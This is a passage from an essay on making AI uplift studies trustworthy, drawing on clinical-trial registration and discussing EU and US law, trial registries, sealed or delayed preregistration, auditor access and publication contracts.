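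Even so, many researchers don't comply. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all. The FDA had not fined anyone. Chan and colleagues report that many protocols still don't adequately describe basics such as the primary outcome or who will be blinded.

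Companies were more likely than universities and hospitals to report their results on time. One likely reason is that companies employ staff to deal with regulators and need those regulators' approval for their next product. Rules seem to work best when somebody checks compliance before giving researchers what they want, and much less well when they rely on fines that nobody collects.

### Who could play these roles for AI developers?

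Journals have little influence over AI developers, who publish safety results in their own reports, but journals and conferences could improve academic uplift studies. The CHI conference, for example, could refuse to review unregistered randomized trials, as medical journals do.

The European Commission comes closest to being a regulator with power over the evidence. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to evaluate frontier models. The code lists human uplift studies as one method, but a developer can follow it without running any. Companies that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. If the AI Office asked for the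 registered plan and analysis code along with the results of every uplift trial, it would do part of a drug regulator's job. Unlike a drug company, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

US state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including for materially false statements about such risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to run trials with people or to register the trials they choose to run. A ban on false statements also does little about weak evidence, because a developer that tests only ten people can truthfully report "no significant uplift"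 even if the trial was too small to detect a real effect.

An ethics board could require registration, but it may never review the trial. US federal rules on research with people mostly cover work that the government funds or regulates, so a developer that pays for its own uplift study often doesn't need a board's approval. And because boards exist to protect participants, they may not consider it their job to check whether a trial is large enough to support a claim about public safety.

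Funders can require grant recipients to register their studies and publish the results, and can withhold the last payment until they publish. This would work well for universities and nonprofits. Anthropic could do the same with the money it has promised for outside trials. But no funder can impose these conditions on a developer's in-house studies.

Outside evaluators could refuse to assess a model unless they can file their plan beforehand and publish whatever they find. This would be difficult because they need the developer's cooperation and may want it again for the next model. A government-backed evaluator would be in a stronger position, especially if a law gave it access.

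### A registry for AI trials

Hill, in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organizations would register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. The assessments could be small pilots or simulations. High-risk systems would have to meet preset safety and trust thresholds before release.

This is much broader than a registry of trials, and it remains a proposal. The published version is a short abstract with no details on who would run the system, who would set the thresholds or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Requiring registration for every major update could also produce thousands of routine entries that nobody reads.

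A registry limited to trials with people would be easier to run and would show outsiders which trials have gone unreported. Suppose a model gives dangerous uplift, and its developer runs five small trials that each have a 50% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one finds nothing significant is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The developer could publish only a trial that found nothing significant. If all five were in a public registry, readers could ask about the other four.

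Registries already accept AI trials, so the main thing missing is an obligation to use them. A regulator could create that obligation without building anything new by disregarding any trial that the developer hadn't registered beforehand.

### Does secrecy rule all this out?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, since some details could help an attacker and others are trade secrets that would help a competitor.

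*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, findings from adversarial tests that could help malicious people, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. None of these covers the number of participants, the time they had, what the control arm could use, who was blinded or the width of the confidence interval. Active Site published all of these details for a trial that modelled the steps of making a virus. It is harder to decide whether to publish results for individual steps, because an attacker could learn from them where AI would help most.

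STREAM recommends giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them, and including a statement from that body in the public report. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues likewise suggested giving different readers different levels of detail, with advisory boards of subject experts judging what is too dangerous to publish.

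### Sealed and delayed registration

A developer can register a plan without making it public. Under STREAM, the developer can tell a credible third party beforehand which results would change its conclusion, and this counts as much as announcing them publicly. In the standard's hypothetical example, a company tells the British and American government institutes what would move its model into a higher risk tier. One criterion is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices.

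Developers could also do this without a third party by using a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The developer publishes the code before the trial and the plan afterwards, so anyone can check that the two match. But a match shows only that the plan existed when the developer published the code. As with private registrations, a developer could file several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, unless a third party holds them all. It could also reveal none of them, though a public list of trials with sealed plans would at least expose that.

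Delayed publication works better for trade secrets than for dangerous details, because the design of an unreleased product stops being secret at launch, while instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. But the plan may come out only after everyone has stopped using the model. It would help if the registry published the plan automatically on a date set at the start, unless an independent board agreed to an extension.

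### Access for auditors

An auditor who can see the full plan, the data and the code can check far more than a reader of the public report. The auditor can rerun the analysis, look for outcomes that the developer dropped and confirm that each deleted passage is sensitive. Such an audit would reach the verification level of the 33 guidelines without making anything dangerous public.

The public then has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for fees or future access. Auditors also see only what the developer gives them, so they too could miss an unregistered trial. If the developer can redact the auditor's findings, as Anthropic did with METR's, readers may not see the most important evidence.

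SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published one.

### Contracts that protect publication

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended using a contract to settle the right to publish before the study begins. A good contract would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to review the paper and ask for the removal of dangerous details, but would not let it change the conclusions or delay publication indefinitely. An independent expert could resolve disputes about which details are dangerous.

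Researchers can't always get such terms. Paskov and colleagues point out that this depends on how much the researchers need the developer, and a small team that can't run its study without special access to an unreleased model has little to bargain with. A contract also protects only outside researchers, since a developer's own staff can't insist on publishing a result their employer wants to keep private.
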